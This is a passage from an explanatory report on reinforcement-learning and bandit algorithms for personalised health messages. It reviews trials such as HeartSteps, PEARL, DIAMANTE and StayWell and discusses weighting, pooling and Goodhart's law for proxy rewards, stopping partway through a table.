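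### What the HeartSteps studies found

Liao and colleagues first compared their algorithm with an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit on simulated users modelled on the 37 participants. Their algorithm earned a higher total reward for 29 of them. The average gain was about 30 units of log steps over 450 decision points, or roughly 7% more steps per decision point if the logarithms are natural. The algorithms differed in both the centring of $A_t$ and the allowance for delayed effects, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

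In a pilot with eight people, average steps after a decision point were 125 higher than in a first week without the app, and step counts rose for seven of the eight. This is weak evidence for the algorithm, because the pilot had no control group and either the app's weekly planning exercises or its messages about sitting could have made people walk more.

For one user in the pilot, the estimated effect of a suggestion dropped below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues judged too high for someone who was not responding. Another user responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. Their responsiveness began to fall around 10 July, but the probability of sending did not start to fall until 16 July. The adjustment for delayed effects lowered it too little and too late, and the team began revising the algorithm.

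Ghosh and colleagues later asked whether the algorithm had really adapted to the 91 people in the trial. This is hard to tell because the algorithm's forecasts depend on its own random choices. If a user happens to walk more after several suggestions, the forecast rises, and a chart of it can then show a steady, convincing trend even when suggestions have no effect on that user. To find out how often this happens, they built 500 artificial copies of the trial. They kept each user's recorded contexts and unexplained variation in steps, set the effect of suggestions to zero and reran the algorithm.

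In the real data, 63 users had enough usable records. For 18 of them, the forecast favoured the same action at least 90% of the time. About a fifth of the artificial trials produced at least that many such users, so that number alone could be due to chance. But for 17 of the 18, the favoured action was sending, and no artificial trial produced as many as 17 users for whom sending was favoured that consistently. Taken individually, 13 of the 18 users' patterns were very unlikely to have come from the algorithm's randomness.

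Sending at nearly every opportunity would have suited these 17 people, so they didn't need carefully chosen timing. Other comparisons did show evidence of adaptation to context. For 39 of 60 users, the forecast consistently depended on whether their recent steps at that time of day had been more variable than usual, and this count again exceeded that in every artificial trial. Location also passed the test, though only 12 users had enough data for it. App use, which the team had added only because they expected it to matter, failed because just 4 of 43 users showed a consistent pattern, fewer than chance usually produced.

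All 91 users received the learning algorithm, so the analysis could not show whether they walked more than they would have under a fixed schedule. It also tested for only one source of error, the algorithm's own randomness, and generated its artificial step counts from the same linear model that the algorithm uses. Gazi and colleagues show an early plan for a fifth deployment of HeartSteps, in which the reward is the user's daily commitment to being active.

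### Measuring the effect of one prompt

The first version of HeartSteps was a micro-randomised trial. It randomised its 37 participants repeatedly, at up to 7,770 decision points in total, where an ordinary trial would randomise each person once. The researchers could then compare the half hours after a suggestion with the half hours after no suggestion, largely within the same people, so such a trial doesn't need a separate control group. For example, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps study, describes a single arm in which everybody uses the app.

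The resulting estimate measures the effect of one more prompt on a person already receiving prompts at the trial's usual rate. In the first version, that rate was about one and a half suggestions a day for someone who was always available, and the estimate may not hold at four a day. The effect can also change during the trial. Liao and colleagues report strong evidence that the suggestions worked less well the longer people had been in the first study. Some participants never interacted with the app, and *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* excludes them, which leaves 27 of the 37.

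If the probability of a prompt is constant, a simple difference in averages is enough. Once an algorithm adapts its probabilities, that difference can be badly wrong. Suppose the app sends Ruth a prompt with a probability of 0.8 on dry days and 0.2 on wet ones. A prompt always adds 100 steps, raising her count from 800 to 900 on dry days and from 200 to 300 on wet ones. Over 50 dry and 50 wet noons, the records would look like this:

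| Weather | Prompt | Noons | Steps each time | Probability of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | 40 | 900 | 0.8 |
| Dry | No | 10 | 800 | 0.2 |
| Wet | Yes | 10 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Wet | No | 40 | 200 | 0.8 |

Ruth averages 780 steps after a prompt and 320 after silence, a difference of 460, most of which is the weather. Inverse probability weighting removes the distortion by dividing each result by the probability of the action that produced it. The 10 wet noons with a prompt then count five times each and the 40 dry ones 1.25 times each, so that both kinds of weather carry equal weight. The weighted averages are

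$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{40\times 900}{0.8}+\frac{10\times 300}{0.2}\right)=600\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{10\times 800}{0.2}+\frac{40\times 200}{0.8}\right)=500$$

and their difference is the true effect of 100 steps. The calculation needs the stored probabilities, and it needs them all to be above zero. If the app had stopped prompting Ruth on wet days altogether, no weighting could recover what a prompt does in the rain.

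### Borrowing data from other users

Real step counts vary far more than the ones in this table. Liao and colleagues mention wristbands that register hand movements as steps, and sensors don't detect much of what affects a person's walking. Suppose that Ruth's half-hour count at noon has a standard deviation of 400 steps across days, and that a prompt adds 50 steps. To estimate that effect with a standard error of 25 steps, which would put it two standard errors above zero, the app would need 512 noons with a prompt and 512 without. That is nearly three years of data, and the programme lasts 90 days.

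Many systems therefore pool data, using one user's responses to inform decisions for others. Gazi and colleagues describe this as trading variance for bias, since early estimates become steadier but lean towards the average person. Under complete pooling, two users in the same recorded state get the same probabilities, however differently they respond. Partial pooling starts each user at the group's estimate and adjusts it as their own data accumulate.

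An unusual user still waits a long time. Suppose that a prompt adds 50 steps for the average user, and that this effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 60. Ruth is an exception, because prompts annoy her, and her own data put the effect at −40. After 90 noons, half with a prompt and half without, the standard error of that figure is about 84. The partially pooled estimate weights each source by its precision:

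$$\frac{60^2}{60^2+84^2}\times(-40)+\frac{84^2}{60^2+84^2}\times 50\approx 20$$

At the end of her programme, the app would still estimate that prompts help her. If her own average stayed at −40, the pooled estimate would take about 220 noons to fall below zero. For a typical user, the same pooling would have prevented many mistakes in the first few weeks.

In the second HeartSteps trial, the algorithm learned separately for each of the 91 users, starting from a prior based on the first trial. Where a feature had a clear effect among the 37 earlier participants, Liao and colleagues used that effect as the starting estimate. For other features, they started from zero and halved the prior's spread, so that only strong evidence from the new user could give the feature much influence. Pooling data among current users would make Ruth's probabilities depend on what happened to other users last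 week. Gazi and colleagues point out that pooling also complicates the later analysis, because standard methods treat people's records as independent.

### Learning from logs

Designers can also use weighting to estimate how well an untried policy would work, such as "prompt Ruth only on dry days". In her 100 noons, the 40 dry noons with a prompt and the 40 wet noons without one are consistent with this policy. Dividing the step count for each of these noons by 0.8, the probability of the choice made, and averaging over all 100 noons gives an estimate of 550 steps under the new policy. Designers call this off-policy evaluation, and they can use it to compare many policies with data they already have. Gazi and colleagues present such offline analysis as one part of a repeating process in which a system learns while it runs, researchers analyse the logs, and a revised system goes out to new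 users.

Commercial systems use the same family of methods. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, trace bandit algorithms from early uses in adaptive clinical trials to marketing and online shops, where they target advertisements and adjust prices, and more recently to mobile health. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, report that the reward in online advertising and recommendation is typically engagement or the click-through rate. A notification service can record many taps, each within seconds, so it is less constrained by a shortage of data than a walking programme is. But reweighting a log of taps can only find the policy that produces the most taps. It cannot show which policy people would have preferred if nobody recorded whether they were glad of the notification.

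Logs of any size have two further limits. The first is that rare actions receive huge weights. If the app had sent a prompt in the rain with a probability of 0.01, each such noon would count 100 times, and one unusual walk could determine the result. The second is that weighting single noons ignores the effect of today's prompt on next week's responses. To capture that effect, an analyst has to compare whole runs of decisions. If the app chose between a prompt and silence by a fair coin, only one ten-day run in 1,024 would match a given ten-day schedule exactly. Designers who care about delayed effects therefore add assumptions, such as the HeartSteps rule that the past matters only through dose.

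Planned exploration makes such models easier to fit. Pulick and colleagues require a minimum share of the actions in every block of days to be chosen uniformly at random, while the rest may follow any rule. They prove that the error in the estimated engagement model then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of days, so halving the error takes about four times as many days.

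### Late data and wrong models

In practice, a learning system can also fail because its updates come late. Gonzalez and colleagues describe LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with hypertension eat less sodium. The decision points are arrivals at a grocery shop or restaurant, which the phone detects by location. The app cannot observe what a person buys, so the reward is whether they open the app within 30 minutes.

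For the first two months, participants in the relevant arm received a notification on 80% of arrivals. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to a learning algorithm, which updated each person's notification probabilities at two and four months. They expected only two to four arrivals a week, so the first update would rest on about 17 to 35 decisions per person. More frequent updates would have added little information and required more computing. However, if a person tires of the notifications in the third month, their probabilities stay the same until the end of the fourth.

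When a context variable was missing, the algorithm treated "unknown" as a category of its own. The designers also had to handle situations that were absent from the earlier data, such as a cold day in a study that had recruited in summer. In that case, they averaged over the known weather categories or used the probability for the nearest one, "cool". Routine checks caught a fault in data collection after a software update, and the team fixed it within days. The team also compared the probabilities that the algorithm had computed with how often it actually sent notifications. The two matched except in three of the ranges examined, which the team considered acceptable. Mismatches matter because inverse probability weighting relies on the recorded probabilities being correct.

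The reward model can be wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated three versions: a simple one in which a notification has the same effect in every context, a complicated one with many interactions, and their own, which adds interactions only as the data come to support them. The simple version did best when the effect of notifications was uniform, but fell far behind the other two when the effect varied strongly with context. Their own version did somewhat worse than the simple one in the first setting and about as well as the complicated one in the second. The complicated version took more than 14 days to run on a single simulated trial, so they could test it on only five trials in each setting.

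A wrong model usually reduces the reward. Guo and Xu show that it can also prevent the policy from settling. In their example, the context is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. The better action earns 1/2 on average in both contexts, and the other earns 1/12. They ran LinUCB, a popular bandit algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward, with a model in which each action's reward is a slope multiplied by the context. The model has no constant term, so it cannot represent rewards like these, which are the same in both contexts. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the algorithm reached one of two outcomes, with sharply different action probabilities for the same context.

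For example, suppose that early chance leads the algorithm to use the better action mainly when the context is 1. The action earns 1/2 there, and after allowing for a little exploration, the fitted slope is about 0.4. The model then predicts a reward of about −1.7 at −4, so the algorithm uses the worse action in that context. The worse action earns 1/12 at −4, which gives it a slope of about −0.02 and a prediction of 0.08, close to what it really earns. Each choice produces data that support it, and the same would have happened if chance had started the algorithm with the better action at −4 and the worse one at 1. In either case the algorithm uses the worse action in half of all situations.

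This happened even though Guo and Xu guaranteed some exploration by keeping every probability at 0.01 or above. Inverse probability weighting did not fully repair the analysis, because the weighted estimates did not follow the bell curve on which the usual confidence intervals depend. Two teams running the same study could therefore end up with opposite policies, and each could report misleading certainty about its results.

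Guo and Xu prove that a policy settles if the summary statistics it relies on settle and its probabilities change smoothly with those statistics near the limit. This favours simple reward models and gradual changes in probability over rules that switch abruptly when one estimate overtakes another. But their proof assumes that contexts arrive independently of the system's earlier actions. Ruth's context includes how tired she is of the app, which depends on the prompts she has already received, so the best policy for her can shift from week to week even if the reward model is right.

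## Trials of learned personalisation

The second HeartSteps trial could not show whether learning makes people walk more. To find out, researchers have to assign people at random to different ways of choosing messages, and the answer depends on what they compare. Suppose half the users of Ruth's app receive learned messages and the other half receive nothing. If the first half walk more, learning may be the cause, but randomly chosen daily reminders might have worked just as well. Comparing learned messages with randomly chosen ones shows whether the selection helps, but not whether the messages are better than no messages. Either difference could also fade after a few weeks. Few trials are designed to test more than one of these things.

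### What ordinary prompts achieve

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary nudges change behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so a pool of published studies tends to exaggerate the average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The correction relies on a statistical model of which results are missing, so the exact figure is uncertain.

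DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided most of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

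Flu vaccination reminders fall within this range. Brietzke and colleagues (2024) report in *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* that text messages raised vaccination by 2.1 percentage points on average in a large 2020 trial at two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. Penn Medicine describes a later trial that assigned more than 52,000 people to standard care or a bundle of nudges. The bundle raised vaccination by 5.1 points, according to ContagionLive (2026), but it also prompted clinicians, so the gain does not measure the effect of patient messages alone. Mehta, one of the researchers, said such nudges can help with hesitancy or inertia but typically fail against active resistance.

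### PEARL: four ways to choose a message

The largest test of learned selection comes from Google. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. Participants were aged 22 to 60 and reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. The control group received no messages, and the other three groups received one a day from the same library, which held 155 messages according to the paper's summary and about 180 according to its methods section. Each message had one of six themes, such as planning, physical ability or the benefits of exercise, and arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., giving 12 combinations of theme and time.

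One group received a random combination each day. For another group, a fixed rule chose messages based on a survey people took when they joined. If Ruth rated her ability to be active at 4 out of 5 and her planning at 2, the rule would give ability a barrier score of 1 and planning a score of 3, so she would receive planning messages three times as often as ability messages. People could also say which time of day they preferred.

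A contextual bandit chose the messages for the last group. Every night, it predicted the reward of each combination from data including a person's survey answers, recent steps and past messages. It learned these predictions from everyone in the group, so Ruth's own responses would have been a small part of the data. It then used the combination with the highest predicted reward 70% or 80% of the time, and otherwise picked one at random. The reward was the person's step count over the next 24 hours relative to their usual count before the study. The bandit had no option to send nothing, so it could not learn when to leave someone alone.

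These are the differences between groups in the change in daily steps since the month before the study. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | Range for month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages v none | +78 | +63 | −102 to 228 |
| Fixed rule v none | +58 | +75 | −87 to 237 |
| Learned selection v none | +296 | +210 | 46 to 374 |
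| Fixed rule v random | −20 | +12 | −148 to 172 |
| Learned selection v random | +218 | +147 | −15 to 309 |
| Learned selection v fixed rule | +238 | +135 | −25 to 295 |

Random messages may have had no effect. Their estimated effect, 63 to 78 steps, is about 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations, close to the average that Maier and colleagues found after their correction. An effect of 0.43 standard deviations would have been almost 900 steps. The month-2 advantage of learned selection over no messages combines an estimated 63 steps from receiving random messages and 147 from replacing them with learned ones, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the selection.

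The fixed rule, though based on behavioural theory, did no better than chance. It sent more messages about physical opportunity than the other methods, and people rated that theme worst. Their comments suggest that these messages often depended on pavements or stairs that weren't there. Messages could not give people places to walk, even when the survey showed that they had few.

Step counts rose by roughly 400 a day in the control group too. Lee and colleagues had selected people whose recent counts were low, and unusually low counts tend to be followed by higher ones. Enrolment also ran from February to June, when the weather improves. In a study that compared people only with their own past, as the HeartSteps pilot did, this rise would have looked like an effect of the messages.

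### The endpoint PEARL missed

The trial's primary endpoint was the change in steps at month 2, tested in four comparisons: random messages against none, the fixed rule against random messages, and learned selection against both random messages and the fixed rule. Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive, so Lee and colleagues adjusted the p-values upwards. The adjusted values were 0.602, 0.883, 0.195 and 0.195, none of them significant, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the trial failed to meet its primary endpoint.

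The four adjusted comparisons did not include the one between learned selection and silence, which has an unadjusted p-value of 0.012. The adjusted values are exactly what the standard procedure gives for the other four comparisons alone. If the comparison with silence had been included as a fifth, its adjusted p-value would have been about 0.06.

However, the standard errors behind these p-values appear to be too large. The standard deviation of daily averages between people was about 1,500 steps before the study and about 2,100 by month 2. If the two monthly averages came from unrelated people, the standard error for learned against random selection would be about 83 steps. Lee and colleagues report 82.8, and the same calculation closely reproduces several of their other figures. But the averages came from the same people, and somebody who walks a lot in one month usually walks a lot in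 the next, so an analysis that accounted for this would be more precise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two months, the standard error would be about 60, and the leads over random selection and the fixed rule would both be significant after adjustment, with p-values of about 0.04.

This recalculation uses published averages and an assumed correlation. Individual-level data could settle the question, but they are proprietary. The missed endpoint is therefore weak evidence against learned message selection, and the best estimate of its advantage over random messages in month 2 is still about 150 steps a day.

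The abstract of the version that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August 2026, under the same main title, does not resolve the matter. In it, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) again name the change at two months as the primary outcome, but for month 2 they report only the significant lead over the control group. They also conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules", although the abstract's only comparison with the fixed rule is from month 1.

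### Who was left in the analysis

Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people, which is 57% of those they randomised, although the paper gives 68%. They excluded people whose devices showed 8,000 or more daily steps before the study, whatever they had reported when they joined. The messages could not have affected that exclusion, because it uses data from before the first one. But to be included, people also needed at least seven days with 500 or more steps in each month of the study, and the messages could have affected who kept wearing the device. The analysis retained 55% of the control group, 57% of the random group and 59% of the other two groups.

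A rough calculation suggests that this difference alone is unlikely to explain the learned group's whole lead of 210 steps. Suppose the learned group kept the same kinds of people as the control group, plus some who would have dropped out without messages. Those extra people would make up about 6% of the learned group, and to produce the lead they would have had to gain about 3,300 steps a day more than everyone else, which is implausible. However, the groups could also have lost different kinds of people at similar rates.

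The paper gives two values for how active participants were at the start. The text reports an average of 5,618 steps with a standard deviation of about 1,500, but the table of participants' characteristics gives around 7,170 with a standard deviation of about 3,070. The second pair cannot be right for people who all averaged below 8,000 steps, because with a mean of 7,170 their standard deviation could not exceed about 2,440. The results are consistent with the lower figures, since only they reproduce the standard errors.

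### Better messages or better matching

Even if the learned group had clearly outperformed the random group, that would not show that the system had learned what suited each person. The learned group received 10% more messages about ability than the random group and 7% more messages in the afternoon. Ability messages were also among the best rated. If they work better for nearly everyone, a designer could get much of the gain by sending more of them to all users, without modelling individuals. PEARL had no group that received the best overall mix of messages, so the trial cannot show how much of any gain came from matching messages to people rather than from finding good messages.

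The learned model relied most on steps before the study, body weight, age and the previous day's steps. Such features can predict how far somebody will walk without helping to choose a message, as with the previous half hour's steps in HeartSteps.

The bandit group's lead over every other group was smaller in month 2 than in month 1, although a system that is still learning should improve. One reason may be that people joined over several months and the bandit pooled their data, so from their first day, later participants could benefit from earlier ones' responses. The bandit may also have made the themes it favoured less effective by repeating them, as Ruth's app does with the planning message. The decline could also be due to chance.

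A further analysis, which followed daily steps throughout the study, does little to decide between these explanations. Its model lets the lead over the control group change over time. The estimated lead is 208 steps at the start of the study and falls by 0.6 steps a day, to about 172 by day 60. Lee and colleagues describe the starting figure as a sustained effect, but the interval for the daily change runs from −3.4 to +2.2, which would allow the lead either to disappear by the end or to grow by more than half. They also suggest that the effects may not last long.

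### Smaller trials with different comparators

Most other trials of learned prompts for physical activity have been far smaller. In the review by Lee and colleagues, samples ranged from 13 to 220 people, with a median below 100.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 people with diabetes to text messages chosen by reinforcement learning or to no messages. The system varied features such as whether a message had a positive or negative framing and whether it mentioned loved ones. Electronic pill bottles measured whether people took their medicine. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that received messages, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1.

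This is a large effect compared with those of most ordinary nudges, but the control group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show how much the learning added. A plain daily reminder might have achieved the same. The gain was 36.6 points among people whose blood sugar was closer to the normal range. If they made up more than about 37% of the participants, the average gain implies that messages lowered adherence among the rest. The trial had 60 participants, so an extreme difference between subgroups may be partly due to chance.

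DIAMANTE, unlike REINFORCE, compared learned message selection with random selection. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group received daily messages that an algorithm selected to increase walking. Another received randomly selected daily messages, and the control group received only a weekly message about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% in the learned group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group. The learned group's trend was an extra 3.6 steps each day (interval 2.45 to 4.78).

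StayWell applied a similar design to mental health. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,121 adults who used the programme for 60 days. All received a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Two groups also received tips based on cognitive and dialectical behavioural therapy. One group's tips were chosen at random, and the other's were chosen by reinforcement learning to raise the mood rating. Depression symptoms fell by 25% overall and anxiety symptoms by 24%, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety).

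The starting and final averages in DIAMANTE and StayWell have the same pattern, even though DIAMANTE looks like a success and StayWell like a failure. DIAMANTE's final step counts below are its starting averages plus its reported gains.

| Measure | Learned | Random | Mood messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE, daily steps at start | 3,197 | 3,698 | 3,480 |
| DIAMANTE, daily steps at end | 3,803 | 3,757 | 3,616 |
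| StayWell, depression score at start | 11.52 | 10.89 | 10.91 |
| StayWell, depression score at end | 8.38 | 8.39 | 8.25 |
| StayWell, anxiety score at start | 10.56 | 9.81 | 9.95 |
| StayWell, anxiety score at end | 7.62 | 7.71 | 7.77 |

In both trials, the learned group started worse off and finished about level with the others. DIAMANTE's learned group gained 547 steps more than the random group, but it had started 501 behind. Groups that start low by chance tend to move back towards the average, so their gains can overstate the treatment's effect. The learned messages may still have helped people who would otherwise have remained behind. But if DIAMANTE's three groups were equal in size and as varied as PEARL's, two group averages would often differ by 400 steps by chance alone. DIAMANTE's much narrower interval depends on a model of how similar one person's daily step counts are to each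 other. Unequal starting points are less of a problem for PEARL's main result, because its published averages imply that the learned group started about 60 steps behind the control group and finished nearly 150 ahead.

### Why StayWell's learner may have struggled

The StayWell algorithm learned separately for each person. Each day it chose one of 19 options (six kinds of tip at three times of day, or no tip), so 60 days allowed about three days per option. Its regression could share some information between options, but mood ratings also vary with many other things in a person's life. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that a model pooled across users, or a longer programme, might have worked better.

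The reward may also have been hard to influence. The algorithm optimised a mood rating taken three hours after a tip, but a skill such as challenging an unhelpful thought might take weeks to affect symptoms.

A coding error also complicates the result, because it kept some people in the learned group from receiving the messages the algorithm was supposed to send. The researchers removed 97 of these people, and removing people from one group after randomisation can make the groups differ. The recorded data contain one marked imbalance. All 378 people in the learned group have an answer about past use of mental health services, but only 196 of 366 in the control group and 142 of 377 in the random group do, a gap too large to be due to chance. If the researchers added the question midway through the trial, many people in the learned group may have joined later than the others.

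The researchers also ran four unplanned subgroup analyses, two by severity of depression and two by anxiety. Among 403 people with few or mild symptoms of depression, scores fell by 1.18 points more under learned selection than under random selection, with an interval from 0.10 to 2.26. They found no significant difference among people with more severe depression or in either anxiety subgroup. One positive result out of four is a reason to run another trial, but it is too early to use it to decide whom to target.

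Arévalo Avalos and colleagues propose that everyone improved because rating one's mood each day is itself a treatment. This is plausible, since daily mood rating is a common part of cognitive behavioural therapy. But people often join a mental health study when they feel bad and improve with time, and StayWell had no group without any messages for comparison.

More messages reduced participation. The control group answered 81% of the mood questions, the random group 76% and the learned group 74%. People who always received a reply after rating their mood also answered slightly less often than those who received one a third of the time. An unanswered question is a sign of burden, and it also leaves the learning system without a reward to learn from.

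### Choosing a message once

A health system that contacts patients once a year before a flu vaccination cannot learn much from any one patient's response, but it can still use one-off targeting with a model trained on earlier patients. Brietzke and colleagues registered a trial of this approach at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. The trial includes the comparison missing from PEARL.

The researchers used machine learning to divide patients in the 2020 trial, which had tested 19 messages, by characteristics such as age, sex, insurance and existing illnesses, and to find which message had worked best for each subgroup. They predicted that sending all patients the best message for their subgroup would have produced up to three times the increase from random assignment, or about six percentage points instead of two.

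Such predictions can be too optimistic. Suppose that 12 messages each raise vaccination by two percentage points among patients like Ruth, and that each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the 12 estimates will then average about 4.4 points. An analyst who accepted that estimate would expect targeting to more than double the effect, when it would change nothing. Testing the rules on patients whose data were not used to create them removes this error, and according to the trial's statistical analysis plan (2025), the researchers trained and tested the algorithm on Geisinger patients. But 2020 was an unusual year for vaccination messages, and only 12 of the original 19 were suitable for reuse in 2024, partly because some of the others referred to a pandemic that was no longer current.

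The new trial randomises patients to one of four groups. One receives only Geisinger's usual communications, and another receives a simple reminder. A third receives the message that performed best overall in 2020, which says that a vaccine is reserved for the patient. In the fourth, each patient receives the message the algorithm predicts will work best for them. If the fourth group does better than the third, the reason must be the matching, because both groups receive messages that did well in the earlier data.

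The registered plan was to include at least 90,000 patients, while J-PAL's summary of the trial gives over 60,000. With 25,000 patients in each of the groups that receive a message, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 28.1%, a much smaller advantage than the earlier analysis predicted. In April 2026, the registry entry still listed no results.

Another flu study gives some reason to expect a modest gain. In *Effects of Lottery Incentives for Influenza Vaccination*, Moran, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2026) used causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect differs between people. The quarter of patients most responsive to a chance of winning money were three to four times as likely to respond as the least responsive quarter. The effect of reminders varied much less. A hospital with a limited budget could therefore gain by choosing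 whom to offer the lottery, which is an incentive and not a nudge, but would gain little by choosing whom to remind. Choosing between messages could still help, because two patients may respond equally well to an ordinary reminder but differ in which wording works best.

### What the outcomes leave out

Vaccination is easier to interpret as an outcome than a step count, because the health record shows the event the programme is meant to produce. But the Geisinger trial counted vaccinations only up to the patient's appointment, so somebody who would have had the vaccine at a pharmacy the following week counted as a success if a message brought it forward by a few days. In REINFORCE, the pill bottle recorded when it was opened, but not whether the person swallowed the medicine. StayWell measured symptoms directly, but the researchers did not check whether anybody followed the tips, so they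 cannot tell whether the advice failed or people ignored it. PEARL measured steps, which can rise without any gain in health, as a later section explains.

In PEARL's exit survey, 37% of the learned group rated the messages favourably for customisation and relevance, compared with 27% of the random group and 25% of the fixed-rule group. The difference might mean that people noticed the personalisation. Some of the approval was general goodwill towards the study, since 11% of the control group also gave favourable ratings despite receiving no messages. Only 28% of the people analysed completed the survey, and those who found the messages tiresome may have been less likely to do so.

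People who left are even harder to learn from. In PEARL, 1,522 participants withdrew, and Lee and colleagues suspect that some in the control group did so because they had received nothing. In StayWell, 54 people texted "stop", and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. If the noon messages irritated Ruth so much that she deleted the app in the third week, she would be missing from a trial's final averages, and the app would receive no more step data from her that could lower its rating of those messages.

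## The proxy reward and the person's real interest

A message that spoils Ruth's lunch but doesn't make her stop using the app may still raise her step count, and the app will then send it again. Whether this is a failure depends on what the step count is meant to represent, and there are several defensible answers.

### Four accounts of real interest

Most learning systems rely on revealed preference, the economists' term for what a person's choices show she wants. By this measure, a message is worth sending if Ruth acts on it. Considered preference is what she would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts, and the usual way to find out is to ask her. Experienced well-being is how her days feel to her, including the minutes after each message. A health outcome is a physical result that somebody else can check, such as her blood pressure in a year.

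These accounts differ on two cases. In the first, Ruth ignores almost every message and rarely walks in the next half hour, but she says she is glad of the messages because they remind her of her plan. In the second, the app displays a streak, the number of days in a row she has walked at noon. Her streak has reached 40 and she has hurt her knee, but she keeps walking so that the count won't reset to zero.

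| Account | Glad of messages she ignores | Keeps the streak on a bad knee |
|---|---|---|
| Observed choice | Stop sending: she does not respond | Keep prompting: she walks every day |
| Considered preference | Keep sending: she wants them | Probably pause: she wants to recover |
| Experienced well-being | Depends on how she feels when one arrives | Unclear: walking hurts, but so would losing the streak |
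| Health outcome | Stop, unless she moves more later in the day | Pause, if the knee needs rest |

Observed choice is less definite than the table suggests. Ruth has not turned the messages off, which is also a choice, so somebody has to decide which of her choices counts. With the streak, she is partly responding to a counter the app shows her.

People's considered preferences depend on how they are asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of letting people specify a social media feed. After an interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline and 29% preferred the baseline. Among people who used a structured manual method, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference.

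Well-being and health each leave out something Ruth may care about. She might accept sore legs to climb the hill to her sister's house, or slightly higher blood pressure to have a quiet lunch. Considered preference comes closest to the requirement that a nudge leave people better off by their own judgement. The other accounts can still inform that judgement, for example if Ruth does not realise that her mood drops after each message. But a system that records only taps and steps relies on observed choice, even if nobody decided that it should.

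### Where the proxy and the interest come apart

Suppose the designers settle on Ruth's considered preference, which is to get fit enough for the hill and keep most of her lunches peaceful. Her noon step count can be a poor measure of this because the app measures badly, stops counting too soon, leaves out downsides or serves an operator with a different aim.

Goodhart's law describes much of this problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now apply the idea to any measure that stops being useful when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

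Random measurement error produces the regressional variant. As in the example of the 12 flu messages, at least part of the best-scoring option's lead is due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule can be used to do it. Systematic error is worse. If Ruth's wristband counts arm movements as steps, a message suggesting desk stretches will score well without getting her out of her chair. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as causal, since the action changes the measure without advancing the goal.

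A short horizon can also produce the causal variant. Before Ruth had the app, she may have walked more at noon on days when she was more active overall, because spare time and energy raised both. A prompt gives her neither time nor energy, so the noon walk may only replace an evening one, which a longer horizon would reveal. Gilbert and colleagues list the choice of horizon and the choice of reward as separate design risks, and extending the horizon would not solve every problem, because even a year's total of steps contains no information about lunch.

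*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with employment and business contracts, which leave things out because a complete version would be impossible or too expensive to write. The designers of Ruth's app could list interruption, guilt and sore knees, but to include them in the reward they would have to measure each one and decide how many steps it is worth. Leaving them out may do little harm at one message a day. It matters more when optimisation pushes the system beyond the conditions in which anybody checked the proxy, which is the extremal variant.

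A separate problem arises when the operator's aim differs from the user's. Gilbert and colleagues observe that Twitter's users presumably do not aim to maximise their time on the site. If a company wants renewals and measures renewals, its measure may be excellent, and Goodhart's law does not explain why Ruth is worse off. The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law arises when somebody other than the company relies on the measure. For example, a health service might pay the company for each active user, and the company might get people to open the app without walking. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

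### From two prompts a day to five

To illustrate the extremal variant, suppose the company lets the app send $n$ prompts a day instead of one. The app measures engagement, which is $10n-n^2$, but not the benefit to Ruth, which is $6n-1.5n^2$ after accounting for the harm from interruptions.

| Prompts a day | Engagement | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
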